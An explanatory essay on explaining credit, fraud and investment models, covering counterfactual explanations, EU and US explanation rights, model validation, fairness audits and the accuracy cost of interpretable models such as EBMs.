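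The choice of model also greatly affected how many of the people refused had a route to approval. On the home-equity data, 22.2 per cent of those refused by logistic regression had no route, compared with 53.1 per cent of those refused by boosted trees. A better explanation could have shown these people that they had no route, but it could not have created one.

Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only features that people could change to get a different decision. The method selects features on that basis, so this result does not show that people would succeed. The researchers also excluded only changes that nobody could make, so the lists can include changes that are impossible for someone with no spare money.

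In a second experiment, the researchers kept the continuous features in the Kaggle data and used boosted trees. For each of the 23,459 people refused, they sampled 500 feasible changes to each changeable feature. One applicant, who was using 99 per cent of the available credit, would have been approved at 66 per cent, refused at 55 per cent and approved again at about 50 per cent. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have qualified by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581.

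A list that names "credit utilisation" or "income" would mislead both applicants. Fewer than 7 per cent of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that would reliably change the decision if it moved past some threshold in the direction people expect. A lender could avoid many of these oddities by requiring the model's score to move in only one direction as each feature rises.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could use responsiveness scores in place of SHAP and LIME, and could withhold explanations from people who can't change their predictions while alerting developers or regulators. This fits poorly with US credit law, under which a lender may not omit a principal reason because the applicant can't change it. People who can't change their predictions may also have the strongest motive to check the record or contest the decision. It would be better to list the reasons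 for the refusal separately from the changes that would lead to approval, and to tell the applicant if there are no such changes.

### Why accurate advice can fail

Even accurate advice may fail once a person acts on it. Changing one feature often changes others. A person who takes out a loan to pay off a credit card lowers their utilisation but has one more loan. The loan model would still approve them, but a model that also counted loans might not. Cheon and colleagues allow for such effects by writing the new case as

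x′ = x + v + z(v)

where v is the change the person makes and z(v) is everything else that changes as a result. Someone still has to know what z(v) is, which requires knowledge of cause and effect that the model does not supply.

People can also change a feature without changing the risk it is supposed to measure. The applicant could pay down the card the day before the bank checks and borrow the money again a week later. The score would be 630, but the debt would be the same. If many people did this, utilisation would become a poorer predictor of default and the bank would have reason to change the model, which would hurt people who had really reduced their debts. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exact thresholds, but not to refuse to show people their own records.

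Lenders also update their models and cut-offs. Suppose the bank raises its cut-off from 625 to 640 during the six months the applicant spends bringing utilisation down. The explanation was true when the bank gave it, but a score of 630 is no longer enough. A bank that gives this kind of advice should say how long it will honour it, or at least warn that the requirements may change. Someone contesting an old decision needs to know which version of the model produced it.

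### Rights in the European Union

The US credit notice covers only one industry, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights in any industry when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract clarified what explanation people can demand under the GDPR.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrets protected the rest. The score it disclosed, however, suggested very good credit standing. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data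 received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores from the six months before and after the rating, to check whether the company's account was accurate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still provide an explanation if its model is complex. The Vienna court hearing the case could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

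Under the judgment, the explanation is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. The right to check that the data are correct comes from another part of the same GDPR article. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with EU law.

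Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. People can ask for this explanation when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

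The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an amendment postponed the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* applies this delay to the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August 2026. However, the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

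### The Colorado and California rules

Two US states have broader rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before the act took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when software's output affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, even if a person makes the final choice.

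Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, including the software's version number and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask how to obtain and correct inaccurate data, and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. Crosman earlier described the law as requiring banks to show customers all the data behind a refusal, which is more than this text requires.

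The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the act does not expressly require the organisation to share them with the person affected. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the state, argues that people can't use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds for the decision. The gap matters more for rejected tenants than for refused borrowers, who receive reasons under federal law.

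The act covers less of medicine than its list of fields suggests. It exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees and most decisions by health-care organisations subject to federal privacy law, so it would not give a patient the right to an explanation of a sepsis alert. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

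The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and published an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that final rules would appear only shortly before businesses had to comply, and asked for at least 12 months. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

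*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April to challenge the earlier act and that enforcement was suspended. It is unclear how far this affects the new act, and both Crenshaw's comments and a legal comparison from late November treat 1 January as its start date.

That comparison, in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), shows that California's rules cover fewer decisions but offer more to the people they cover. They apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by having a person review the output along with other relevant information, if that person understands the output and has real authority to decide. Where the rules apply, people can ask how the software processed their data, what output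 it produced and how the business used that output. The business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, though there are exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | Help with correcting a record | Help with contesting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notice rules | Refusals of credit | Names the factors, but need not show the data | Specific and accurate principal reasons |
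| GDPR | Significant decisions by software alone | Access to the data, and correction of errors | An explanation, and usually human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems | None added | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado act | Decisions that software materially influences, in listed fields | Instructions for obtaining and correcting data | Human review where commercially reasonable |
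| California rules | Decisions in which software substantially replaces people, in listed fields | A separate right in the state's privacy law | Information about the software's logic, and generally an opt-out or appeal |

None of these laws clearly requires an organisation to tell people what would get them a better result. The EU judgment comes closest, since it allows a court to accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient.

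### When the explaining party has opposed interests

A bank that refuses a loan usually wants the decision to stand, while the applicant may want to contest it. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this conflict makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for their legal purposes. Whoever produces one has to choose a method, its settings and often a reference case, and there is generally no agreed correct explanation to check the result against. The bank can therefore choose an explanation that suits its interests without lying, and the applicant can't show that the explanation is wrong.

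In the loan model, a bank that wanted to avoid a dispute about its utilisation data could remove utilisation from the notice simply by using the approved profile that scores 640 as the reference. A developer looking for bugs has the same choices but no motive to exploit them. Bordt and colleagues concluded that other mechanisms could often achieve the laws' aims better.

Cheon and colleagues want explanation laws to set clearer rules about what explanations contain and how companies construct them. If a regulator fixed the method and the reference case in advance, a lender would have less room to pick a convenient explanation, although it would still decide which features to build and how to group them.

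Regulators could also prefer statements that they can check. Anyone with access to the model can run it once to test whether low utilisation would have led to approval. A Shapley value of −80, by contrast, is correct only for a particular reference case. But a lender can still choose which true statements to give, for example by mentioning only the harder of two routes to approval.

Another remedy is to let a neutral party examine the system, as the EU Court of Justice requires when a company claims trade secrecy. This addresses the imbalance more directly than any explanation method, but it can be very slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later, and the Vienna court then still had to apply it.

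Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the lender's explanation alone, but a weaker reason to abolish the duty to explain. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was inadequate, but it gave the Vienna court a statement to check against the company's own rating. The court doubted the explanation because it suggested that the customer had very good credit, when the company had rated the same customer as unable to pay €10 a month.

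## What banks and their supervisors need to check a model

The applicant who scored 530 needs to understand one refusal, but the bank also has to decide whether it should be using the model at all, and explaining one case helps little with that. A refusal notice can accurately reflect a bad model's decision. If the 40-point deduction for combining high utilisation with late payments were a mistake, the notice would still be correct to list both features as counting against the applicant.

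The bank therefore needs a global explanation that covers everyone the model might score. An average over all applicants can hide differences between them, as the partial dependence plot for utilisation did. The bank also needs repayment records to check whether the model is right, because an explanation only describes the model.

### Validating the loan model

Model validation means checking that a model performs as expected and finding out where it doesn't. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, divides validation into three parts: assessing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. According to the guidance, measures of interpretability may be a more practical check on the design of some models than an evaluation of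 the theory behind them. It also recommends that the people who challenge a model have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed.

A validator could begin by checking whether the relationships in the model are plausible. Suppose that every 40 points lost doubles the odds of default, and that 1 per cent of borrowers with none of the three problems default. The model then implies a default rate of about 2.8 per cent for borrowers with only high utilisation and 2.3 per cent for those with only late payments. It implies 12 per cent for borrowers with both, but would imply 6.4 per cent without the extra deduction. The validator needs to know which of these two figures is closer to the actual default rate.

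The bank may struggle to find out, because it refuses everyone who has both problems and so gets no new repayment records for them once the model is in use. It has to rely on its earlier loans or other lenders' records, or approve a small random sample of these applicants as a test.

Next, the validator uses data from a downturn to check whether the relationships hold in one. If the odds of default double for everyone, the model still ranks people correctly. An applicant who scores 665 is then as risky as one who scored 625 before, so the bank can keep the model and raise its cut-off by 40 points.

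A change in what a feature measures is more serious. Someone who owes $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit has a utilisation of 40 per cent. If the card company becomes more cautious and halves the limit, utilisation rises to 80 per cent although the person has borrowed nothing more. Utilisation now partly measures the card company's caution, so the old deduction for high utilisation may be too large.

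The same kind of analysis can identify which features drive drift, meaning a gradual change in the model's inputs or accuracy. Suppose the average score falls by 10 points in a year, while the share of applicants with high utilisation rises from 30 to 45 per cent. In both years, 20 per cent of applicants at each level of utilisation have late payments. The increase in high-utilisation applicants lowers the average by 0.15 × (60 + 0.2 × 40) = 10.2 points, which accounts for the fall.

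Feature attributions cannot show that people with the same features have become more likely to default. The model's formula has not changed, so the attributions for those people stay the same. A validator can detect this drift only by comparing predicted with actual defaults, which takes time because borrowers do not default immediately.

Finally, the validator has to establish where the bank should not use the model. A person who has never borrowed has no high utilisation and no late payments, so the loan model gives them 680 points, mostly for having no record, and the bank approves them. The bank could restrict the model to people with at least one existing account and send the others to a loan officer. It would also need to test the model again before using it for, say, small-business loans.

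### Making a score move in one direction

A directional constraint, also known as a monotonicity constraint, forces a score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. For utilisation, it requires that

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in utilisation and x has the lower value

where f is the score. The loan model already meets this condition. Suppose, though, that the few borrowers in the training data with both high utilisation and late payments happened to repay well, and the model learned to add 70 points for the combination instead of subtracting 40. High utilisation would then raise the score by 10 points for anyone with late payments. If the eight profiles were equally common, the partial dependence plot would still slope downwards, by 25 points, so a validator who looked only at the average would miss the fault.

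In gradient-boosted trees, the software can apply the constraint as it builds each tree. A tree repeatedly splits cases into two groups, such as those with utilisation below and above 50 per cent. The software rejects any split that would give the higher-utilisation group the better score, and it limits later splits so that they cannot reverse the order. The model adds up the trees' scores, so raising utilisation alone cannot improve the total score.

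Such a constraint prevents cases like the one Cheon and colleagues found, where lowering utilisation further turned an approval back into a refusal. It doesn't guarantee that a change made in practice will help, because changing one feature can also change others.

The constraint can also be wrong. People who never use their cards may be riskier than people who use them a little, perhaps because the lender knows less about them, and a constrained model could not learn this. A bank should therefore have evidence for each direction it imposes and check whether the constraint makes predictions worse for particular groups.

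### What US guidance asks of banks

The Federal Reserve's guidance, dated 17 April 2026, replaces guidance from 2011 and is not binding. It states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act if poor management of models results in unsafe practices or breaks the law.

In the new version, regulators ask banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on what the model is for and how much business relies on it. For an immaterial model, banks may only need to keep it on a list and watch its performance. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning, such as a gradient-boosted credit model, but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

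The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. At the same time, it withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI they excluded from the guidance.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed more at generative AI and agents. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the framework, using the US administration's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the consequences of a failure rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026),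 explainability is one factor a bank could consider when it classifies a use of AI, but the framework creates no new requirements.

Banks should still expect examiners to ask about AI. Regulators had begun doing so during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Their umbrella group had published questions and risk tiers for examiners, Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

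*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets binding requirements for systems that assess creditworthiness, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, although most of these are not yet in force.

The US guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the EU act is also meant to protect people's fundamental rights. A model that overcharges some customers might make a bank more money, so a validator concerned only with the bank's losses could overlook the overcharging.

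### Features that stand in for race or sex

US lenders may not use race or sex to decide who gets credit, but other features can carry much of the same information. A validator can test for this by training a second model to predict race or sex from the lending model's features, much as Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The validator should test the features together, since two of them may reveal race only in combination.

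If the second model succeeds, the lending model could be using that information, but may not be. To check, the validator can change or remove the suspected features and see how approvals change for each group. A feature that affects groups differently may still be a legitimate predictor of default, and removing such features did little to improve fairness when Blattner, Stark and colleagues tried it.

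Inspecting features can also miss unfair treatment when no feature is a proxy for group membership. Suppose a model's only feature is the length of a person's credit history, and two groups of equal size have the same mix of histories. Among people with short histories, 10 per cent of the first group default and 14 per cent of the second. A model that ignores group membership predicts 12 per cent for all of them. If the interest rate depends on predicted risk, people with short histories in the first group pay too much for their risk, and those in the second pay too little.

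A lender therefore has to examine results as well as features. It usually starts with the ratio between two groups' approval rates, but a low ratio may reflect only a difference in risk. Statisticians can try to adjust for risk, but an adjustment that leaves out some of the lender's features can mislead. An adjustment that includes them all will show no separate effect of race if the model doesn't use race, even if the model's predictions are systematically wrong for one group.

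### An audit based on profit

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by comparing how profitable loans to different groups turned out to be. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, made through a US online lending platform that set approvals and interest rates automatically. Loans to each group should earn similar returns if the lender prices risk correctly, so if loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk.

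The measure of profit was the internal rate of return, the rate r at which

amount lent = sum over all months t of (repayment in month t) / (1 + r)^t

which the researchers converted to an annual rate. Default rates would have been a poorer measure. A lender could approve everyone with a risk below 10 per cent, and still see more defaults in a group whose approved members mostly had risks of 8 per cent than in one where most had risks of 2 per cent.

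Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men therefore received favourable terms, and women paid too much.

The researchers tested two other explanations. One was that the lender accepted lower returns from safer groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, and the lender's own profit targets for them were among the highest. The other was that some groups were better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. The gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

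The most likely cause was error in the risk estimates. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same features, without race or sex. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Their model only approximated the lender's score, but the real loans showed a matching pattern. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

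Adding race and sex to the reconstructed model corrected the errors. The AUC, the measure of accuracy used in the X-ray studies, barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667, so a validator who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no reason to worry about either version. The corrected model would lower the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raise it by 1.5 points for women. Using this model would be illegal because it would treat people differently by race and sex.

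The audit examined prices, and a profit test cannot detect every kind of discrimination. A lender that rejected creditworthy Black applicants at random but priced loans to the rest correctly would pass the test. The platform also had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names, which may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they were.

When the researchers wrote, they thought that such disparities could be unlawful even if unintended. The CFPB rejected this reading of the act in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the "effects test", arguing mainly that the act's wording does not refer to effects. It was also concerned that liability for effects could push lenders to consider race when they design their policies. The audit gives this concern some support, since the correction that worked there used race, but it also shows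 that ignoring race can leave prices that do not match risk.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers unintended effects, known in law as disparate impact. The October lawsuit against the rule was the second, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Meanwhile, federal supervisors are checking less. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the OCC removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations.

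Lenders may still need these tests under other laws. The Supreme Court has allowed claims over unintended discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. New Jersey also has a disparate-impact rule, but mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### Fraud detection in 200 milliseconds

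A bank has to accept or block a card payment almost immediately, although it can spend weeks validating a credit model and days considering a loan. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a European retail bank's fraud model, which blocks suspicious payments or sends them to an analyst. The model consists of 250 gradient-boosted trees and must calculate 87 features, score the payment and produce an explanation within 200 milliseconds.

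Only some of the figures in the case come from measurements of the model.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and fraud rate | About 4.2 million a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent | Reported for the bank's system |
| Accuracy | AUC of 0.974; 83% of frauds caught; 71% of alerts correct | Measured on held-out data |
| Time needed for an explanation | SHAP under 50 ms, similar past cases about 60 ms, LIME about 80 ms, counterfactuals about 100 ms | Assumed from typical run times |
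| Quality of each explanation method | Scores from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as ease of audit | Assigned by the researchers, largely from earlier literature |
| Blocked payments that need a counterfactual | 2–5% | Estimated |

If the measured accuracy held for a full day's payments, the model would catch about 2,790 of 3,360 frauds and wrongly flag about 1,140 legitimate payments. Customers whose payments it blocks usually want to prove they made the payment, rather than learn how to behave differently next time. The analyst needs to know what looked unusual, such as a new device or a purchase far from home.

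Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactual explanations for disputes and analysts' reviews, and, for auditors, a weekly decision tree that imitates the model. Using different methods for these purposes is sensible, but the scores behind the recommendation are fragile. SHAP ranked first largely because the researchers gave it 4 out of 5 for efficiency and gave counterfactuals 3. If both had received a 3, their formula would have produced a tie.

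An auditor checking the imitation tree should ask how many of the payments flagged by the model the tree also flags, because overall agreement can be misleading. The model flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments, so a tree that never flagged anything would agree with it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Most explanations also probably don't need to meet the time limit, since nobody reads one in 200 milliseconds. The bank could save the feature values and model version, then produce the explanation when a customer complains or an analyst opens the case.

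Counterfactual explanations of fraud decisions can help thieves, a risk that mostly doesn't arise in lending. One of the paper's examples tells the cardholder that the bank would have allowed the payment if it had been under £120 and the merchant's country had matched the cardholder's registered location. A thief could use this information just as well, so the bank should verify who is asking before it reveals a threshold. The EU's AI Act also treats the two uses differently, classing credit scoring as high-risk but not systems that detect financial fraud.

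### What drives returns and risk

Investment managers use models to choose what to buy, so there is no applicant to notify. A portfolio manager mainly wants to know what drives the portfolio's returns and risk, and a feature attribution for the model's forecast shows neither directly. Suppose a model predicts that a share will beat the market by 3 per cent because it is cheap, but the share and the market both rise by 12 per cent. The attribution would show that cheapness drove the forecast, even though it contributed nothing to the share's return.

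The drivers of risk can change even when the portfolio does not. Take a portfolio whose exposure to the stock market gives it a volatility of 15 per cent a year, and a separate bet on cheap shares with a volatility of 5 per cent. If the two move independently, the total variance is 15² + 5² = 250, and the bet accounts for 10 per cent of it. If their correlation rises to 0.6 in a crisis, the variance becomes

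15² + 5² + 2 × 0.6 × 15 × 5 = 340

The last term, 90, comes from both sources of risk jointly, like the 40-point deduction in the loan model. The Shapley value splits it equally, which raises the bet's share to about 21 per cent. A manager who saw only the calm-period figure would underestimate how much the bet could hurt in a crisis, so the explanation should give both figures.

Checking an investment model against outcomes is much harder than checking a credit model. A bank sees thousands of borrowers repay or default, while a fund has one return each year. Suppose a strategy really beats the market by an average of 2 per cent a year, with a volatility of 10 per cent around that average. It would take about (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years of returns before its measured average outperformance was likely to be two standard errors above zero. Making many separate bets can shorten this period, but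 only if the bets are reasonably independent. Investment managers therefore have to rely more on whether the model's drivers make economic sense. This is weaker evidence because it is easy to think of a plausible explanation for a pattern that arose by chance.

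## When an interpretable model costs accuracy

A validator who can read a model can check the model itself, whereas a validator of a black box has to rely on tests and summaries. Interpretable models would therefore save banks and hospitals a good deal of trouble, as long as they predict well enough. The cost of choosing one is

cost = performance of the best available model − performance of the best interpretable model

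where developers train and test both models on the same data. If the best available model happens to be interpretable, the cost is zero.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model, researchers have to compare the best interpretable model with the best black-box model. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression had an AUC 0.09 lower than neural networks on one dataset, but a better interpretable model might have narrowed that gap.

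The performance lost by simplifying a model also depends on the measure used. Suppose the loan model is the most accurate one available, and the bank simplifies it by dropping the extra 40-point deduction for high utilisation combined with late payments. The two lowest scores rise from 550 and 530 to 590 and 570. Both are still below 625, so every decision stays the same, and so does the order of the eight profiles. The simpler model therefore performs just as well on the number of correct decisions and on AUC. But under the default rates assumed earlier, it would roughly halve the predicted default rate for borrowers with both problems. A bank that used these predictions to set interest rates would charge those borrowers too little.

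### Many models that fit equally well

Simplifying a model often costs little because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a small tolerance ε, the set of good models contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε

The set of models with about the same accuracy tends to be large when outcomes depend partly on chance. Two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay, perhaps because one loses a job, and no model can distinguish them in advance. Once a model has captured the main patterns, extra complexity mostly fits random variation in the training data. Many models then reach about the same accuracy, and the more varied they are, the more likely some are simple.

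Even models of the same type can rely on a feature to different degrees and be almost equally accurate. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained interpretable models to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first model, sex was the fourth most important feature, with an average contribution of 0.437. They then tuned the model to reduce the difference between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. Sex fell to tenth place, with a contribution of 0.140, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928.

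*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

A dataset may have no good simple model. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever an odd number of three fair coins land heads. No single coin or pair of coins gives any information about the outcome, so a model that only adds up the effects of single coins and pairs would predict no better than chance when fitted in the usual way. A model that combined all three coins could predict the outcome perfectly. Medical and financial data are unlikely to be this extreme, but the only way to find out how much accuracy a simple model loses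 on a particular dataset is to train both kinds of model.

### How additive models work

The strongest interpretable models for tables are often additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and g converts the outcome to a scale on which these terms can be added. For a probability, that scale is usually the log-odds.

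Suppose a pneumonia model starts with a score of −2.5, and a patient's age adds 1.0, a blood test adds 0.8 and asthma subtracts 0.3. The total of −1.0 corresponds to a 27 per cent risk of death. If a doctor rejects the asthma effect and sets it to zero, the total becomes −0.7 and the risk 33 per cent. The effect of a measurement can also follow a curve, unlike the straight lines of ordinary logistic regression, so the model could learn that both low and high body temperatures are dangerous.

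A well-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. The software builds the curves gradually:

1. It starts with the same prediction for everyone.
2. It trains a small decision tree that uses only the first feature to correct the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the predictions.
3. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then goes back to the first and repeats the cycle many times.
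4. It adds up all the trees that used a given feature, which produces that feature's curve.
5. It repeats the whole process on different samples of the training data and averages the curves.

In ordinary boosted trees, each tree can use many features at once, so the model can't be separated into one curve per feature. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees perform much better than a single decision tree but are less interpretable.

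An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. The loan model's 40-point deduction is one such term. Pair terms can make a model more accurate, but 40 features form 780 pairs, which is too many heat maps for anyone to study, so the software looks for the pairs that matter most.

### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

Rudin's argument for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions begins with the claim that a simple explanation of a black-box model cannot be completely faithful to it. If the explanation reproduced the model exactly, nobody would need the black box. If a simple imitation of a bank's lending model agrees with it in 90 per cent of cases, a refused applicant cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10 per cent. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

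Rudin also argued that people overestimate how much accuracy they would lose. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later paper by Rudin and others, adds that most benchmarks keep the data and the measure of success fixed. But developers can revise both after they see what a model has learned. An interpretable model might help them find a fault such as the asthma pattern and make better predictions than the benchmark would suggest. The paper concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible", instead of black boxes with explanations.

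The objection about faithfulness is strong against explanations that imitate a model, but weaker against some others. For example, a counterfactual explanation is completely faithful if the bank has checked it by running the model, although it covers only one change to one case.

When many models are good, the patterns an interpretable model shows can also depend on which one is chosen. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared algorithms for fitting additive models on ten datasets, including records of intensive care patients, and found that different algorithms revealed different patterns. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) likewise notes that additive models can predict about equally well with quite different curves. A doctor who reads one model's curves learns what that model does, but would be wrong to treat them as established facts about the disease.

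Other critics reply that thorough testing matters more than being able to read a model, or that explanations have not reliably helped clinicians notice errors. Interpretable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially small or sparse models needed significantly more time. Longer training seems a minor drawback when an error could deny someone a loan or harm their health, but a considerable loss of accuracy would be much more serious.

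### Measured costs on tables

The choice of interpretable model matters most when the task is to predict a number, such as a price. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best on these tasks, and that linear models did worst. When the task was to choose between two categories, such as default and repayment, EBMs had a slight advantage, but there was no stable ranking. A developer who tries only a linear model could therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, especially when predicting numbers. The study did not compare these methods with black-box models.

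Several smaller comparisons with black boxes have found little or no cost. Liyanage and Thayasivam report these AUCs from the documentation of the EBM software:

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict high income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Detect heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Detect card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

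The interpretable model loses no accuracy in any of the three rows, but the figures come from the software's developers, and the heart disease results varied too much between runs to rank the methods reliably. Liyanage and Thayasivam's own EBMs scored 0.929, 0.887 and 0.983.

Their fraud results also show why a bank should check more than the AUC. Tuning raised the AUC from 0.9828 to 0.9832, but the tuned model caught 93 of the 123 frauds, down from 97, and false alarms rose from 10 to 13.

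Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with five kinds of black box on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive. But additive models that learn each curve with a small neural network are often less accurate than XGBoost, according to *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025).

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, introduced a much larger comparison. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, including home-equity credit and hospital readmissions. Other developers can add their models to the public leaderboard. One of its measures is how much lower the error of the best method is on each dataset:

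error reduction still available = (method's error − best error) / method's error

*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the averages for October 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries. The next table gives these averages, and lower figures are better. The boosted trees, EBM and linear model are tuned versions that combine several settings.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 datasets with numerical outcomes |
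|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model (LimiX-2) | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Pretrained model (Kumo-Tabular) | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Additive model (EBM) | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The pretrained models are neural networks that have learned from many other tables. A user supplies the labelled rows of a new table, and the network predicts the outcomes of further rows without additional training. These networks are black boxes; TabAbax, for example, has about 29 million parameters. Mislabelled rows in the user's table can also make their predictions worse without warning.

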